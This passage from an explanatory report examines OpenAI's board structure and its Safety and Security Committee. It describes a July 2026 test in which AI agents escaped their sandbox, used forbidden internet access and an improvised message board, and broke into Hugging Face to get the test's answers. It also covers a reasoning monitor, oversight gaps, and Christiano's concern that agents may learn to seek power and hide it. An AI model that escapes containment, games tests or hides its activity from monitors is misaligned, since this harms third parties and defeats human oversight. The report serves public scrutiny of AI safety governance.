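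The California Attorney General requires that at least one "current" Foundation director, in addition to the chair, serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means a director who was in office when OpenAI signed the memorandum in October 2025, Christiano does not qualify, and one of the directors then on both boards should have left OpenAI Group's board. None has. If it means anyone who is a director at the deadline, Christiano qualifies. The first reading fits the wording better and matches what OpenAI promised at the recapitalization.

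OpenAI's critics have not insisted on that reading. Not For Private Gain had asked for a new director with relevant expertise, and Christiano fits that description well. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment "just barely" met California's requirement, but objects that the two boards still overlap almost completely.

Appointing Christiano instead of moving a sitting director made little difference to the share of the Foundation's directors who also serve on OpenAI Group's board. That share is 82% today and would otherwise be 80%, or eight of ten. But the appointment added a shared director who votes at OpenAI Group, and it gave the safety committee a second AI researcher.

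Neither attorney general appears to have said publicly whether OpenAI has met the condition. If California's attorney general decides that it has not, the dispute would go to the Superior Court in San Francisco under the memorandum.

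## Whether the board controls decisions on safety

In the recapitalization, the Foundation kept more power over safety than over anything else. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a model's release, and directors are not allowed to consider profits when they decide on safety. But OpenAI's most serious known safety failure happened in internal testing, before any release, and there is no public evidence that the committee knew about the warning signs.

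### How the committee became independent of management

The board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024 to advise it on critical safety and security decisions. Taylor chaired the committee, and Altman, D'Angelo and Seligman also joined from the board. The other members were five senior employees, including OpenAI's chief scientist and its head of security. OpenAI had just begun training its next major model, and it gave the committee 90 days to review its safeguards and recommend changes to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Nakasone joined the committee in June and Kolter in August.

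Altman's membership of the Safety and Security Committee was a weakness, since he ran the company whose safety decisions it was reviewing. In September 2024 the board turned the committee into an independent oversight body. Altman, Taylor and the employees left the committee. Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members, The Decoder reported.

The SSC had four members just after the recapitalization. Kolter told the Associated Press at the time, in an interview carried by SecurityWeek, that its work went well beyond "existential concerns" to the whole range of safety problems in widely used AI systems. Christiano became the fifth member in September 2026. OpenAI seems to have announced no departures, so the current members are presumably Kolter, Christiano, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. The last three are also voting members of OpenAI Group's board, and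 D'Angelo has business ties to OpenAI. Altman's exit from the committee removed the most direct conflict of interest, but most of its members still help run the company they oversee.

### What the committee can legally do

On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must put the mission first. Under the California memorandum, they may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest", and the same rule binds the members of the SSC. If delaying a model would cost OpenAI a billion dollars in sales, the directors may not count shareholders' loss as a reason to release it. They can still argue that the mission itself requires speed, for example because a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead.

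The memorandum also requires a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security in developing and deploying models. The committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

As an observer on OpenAI Group's board, Kolter can also attend its committee meetings and see any additional safety material the board receives. But this access does not reveal problems that management has not reported to the board.

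The memorandum expressly lets the SSC stop a model from being released to the public, but it addresses training and internal testing only through the committee's general authority to oversee "processes and practices" in model development. That authority is probably broad enough for the SSC to demand changes to an internal test, but it is unclear whether management must ask for approval before starting one.

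OpenAI has not published the documents that could show whether the board controls decisions on safety. These are the board resolution of 15 September 2024, which defines the committee's authority, and the contract that creates the approval right. California's attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract and to advance notice of any material change in the committee's authority.

Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has also never explained which decisions count as "safety and security". If OpenAI Group treats a decision as commercial, its directors may consider shareholders' interests and the SSC has no right of approval. OpenAI's decision to contract with the Pentagon, for example, could be classed as either commercial or a matter of safety and security, and Not For Private Gain has asked whether the SSC reviewed it.

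### How the committee has used its authority

The best evidence that the SSC has real power is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes the trial transcript, in which he said that the SSC had twice formally asked to delay a model, and that its questions before the final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He said management had not pushed back.

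This is sworn testimony from the person best placed to know, and Not For Private Gain, which is generally critical of OpenAI, rates the company compliant on this condition. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. The lack of pushback could mean that management accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked it to give up much.

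Critics mainly doubt that the SSC has the means to do its job. The *OpenAI Report Card* says only that the SSC "technically exists on paper". The SSC's members are part-time directors, and as of September 2026 Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that anyone on the Foundation's staff worked on overseeing the company. The Foundation had hired people for grantmaking and general operations, but it had no chief executive.

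The SSC could ask for its own analysts under the Foundation's support agreement with OpenAI Group. It may already have help that OpenAI has not disclosed. If not, it depends on the company's employees for nearly everything it knows about a model. Some of the teams it could have consulted no longer exist. According to the Report Card, OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years, including the one responsible for preparing for severe risks.

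Taylor's testimony at the same trial added to the critics' concern. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he answered that OpenAI Group is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see the Foundation as an overseer. The question was about research, so Taylor may not have had the SSC in mind. But he chairs both boards, and he left out the Foundation's most important power over the company.

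### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. The AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, to find the test's answers. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research systems.

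OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, as well as forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal server. The security team closed the weaknesses it had found, and the tests resumed. OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the server failure did not know about the message board or understand its significance. It also said that these tests ran without its monitoring system, which checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The version in use by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

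OpenAI's account does not mention the SSC. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that it did not know whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures or had any part in the decisions that followed. The committee probably did not know the most important facts, because the leaders who would presumably have briefed it did not know them. Kolter's right to see the board's papers would not have helped. An analyst working for the SSC inside the company might have helped, since the team that saw the first signs in May was not the team that handled the incident in July.

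The committee's role after the intrusion is better documented. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, it said it was regularly briefing the SSC on new controls that would slow research. It carried out its review of the incident "with oversight from" the SSC, and a week later promised to go through the completed review with the committee. These statements show that management kept the committee informed, but not that the committee ordered any of the changes or decided when testing could restart.

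Not For Private Gain says the incident may put OpenAI in breach of the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. It cites a decision on 27 June, when staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". That was a serious mistake, but the rule binds directors and members of the SSC, and there is no evidence that any of them took part in the decision or that anyone was thinking about profits. The incident is better evidence of a gap in the rule, which does little good when employees make important safety decisions without the directors knowing.

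### The decisions on Astra

OpenAI became more cautious after the intrusion. It paused some training while it strengthened its security. In early August it said it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model not involved in the intrusion, had critical cyber capabilities. It said it would slow Astra's development until it had adequate safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, Forlini reported that OpenAI would restrict the model's advanced cyber features when it released it (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, 2026).

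OpenAI has since released Astra. The SSC could have stopped the release, so the committee must at least have accepted it. In late September the company held back an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

These decisions delayed valuable products, which makes it harder to argue that OpenAI always puts speed first. But they are weak evidence that the board controls safety decisions, because management could have made all of them without the SSC. The company's Preparedness Framework, its own rules for deciding when a model is safe enough, already required it to slow work on Astra.

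The framework also had gaps. Not For Private Gain found that as of September 2026 the framework, last revised in April 2025, did not reflect the SSC's power to stop a release. OpenAI had planned to add safeguards for models with critical capabilities before it built one, but it was still working them out when it gave Astra that designation. In August the company promised to update the framework. An update that specified when management must go to the SSC, including before risky internal tests, would make the committee's authority much clearer.

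### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the intrusion and other incidents. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to the complaint. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by withholding details.

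OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The suit does not appear to rely on the California memorandum. Xinhua describes claims under the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. These laws give Bonta remedies that the memorandum lacks. He is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

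In May a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organisations critical of OpenAI had asked him to revisit the memorandum in light of evidence from Musk's trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The lawsuit apparently leaves the memorandum unchanged. But because the Foundation is a defendant, the case could produce evidence of what the SSC knew before the intrusion and what it did about it.

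### Christiano's appointment

Christiano joined the SSC seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion. He wrote that there is now a meaningful risk of humanity permanently losing control of AI "in the very near term", and that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He estimated the risk at about 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and stressed that these figures were subjective.

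Christiano's argument starts with the automation of AI research. Once AI systems can do all of this research, improving them would also make them better researchers, and progress could accelerate sharply. He thinks full automation could be several months to several years away. Meanwhile, developers train agents to earn as much reward as possible, which could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He wrote that recent incidents suggest this danger is more than theoretical.

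Christiano said he joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". He did not mean his decision as an endorsement or a criticism of the company's safety practices, and he urged people to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify. He said the other SSC members, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leadership were taking the issues seriously.

One reader of Christiano's statement on the web forum LessWrong trusted him to leave and explain why if the role turned out to be useless. Others asked whether he would speak out, since he had signed a non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI when he left in 2021 and had not discussed it publicly. Christiano replied with a detailed explanation and said he owns no OpenAI shares. Another reader objected that the power to delay releases does not address the main danger, which comes from training models and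 running them internally. The Hugging Face intrusion supports that objection.

The recusal that the OpenAI Foundation announced for Christiano's government job should keep him from judging OpenAI or its competitors on the government's behalf. It also means the Center for AI Standards and Innovation loses his help with model testing, which was part of his work there. The recusal does not apply at OpenAI, so he can take part fully in the SSC's decisions.

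If the SSC decides by majority, Christiano and Kolter need one more vote to halt a release. Christiano may also recognise a dangerous pattern in a technical report that a lawyer or a general would miss, and his resignation in protest would embarrass OpenAI. But he is another part-time director, and his expertise will help little if warnings do not reach him. The committee probably needs its own staff, with direct access to OpenAI's internal testing, more than it needs a third researcher.

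### The annual mission report

OpenAI could answer many of these questions in the public report on its mission that the California memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish at least once a year. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use the first report to define "safety and security", say when the SSC has intervened, describe the committee's resources and name the directors whom OpenAI Group considers independent.

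The first anniversary of the recapitalization was 28 October 2026, but OpenAI does not seem to have published a report by early December. The memorandum sets no exact date. The report is more than a month late if "annually" means within a year of the recapitalization, but OpenAI has until the end of December if it means once per calendar year.
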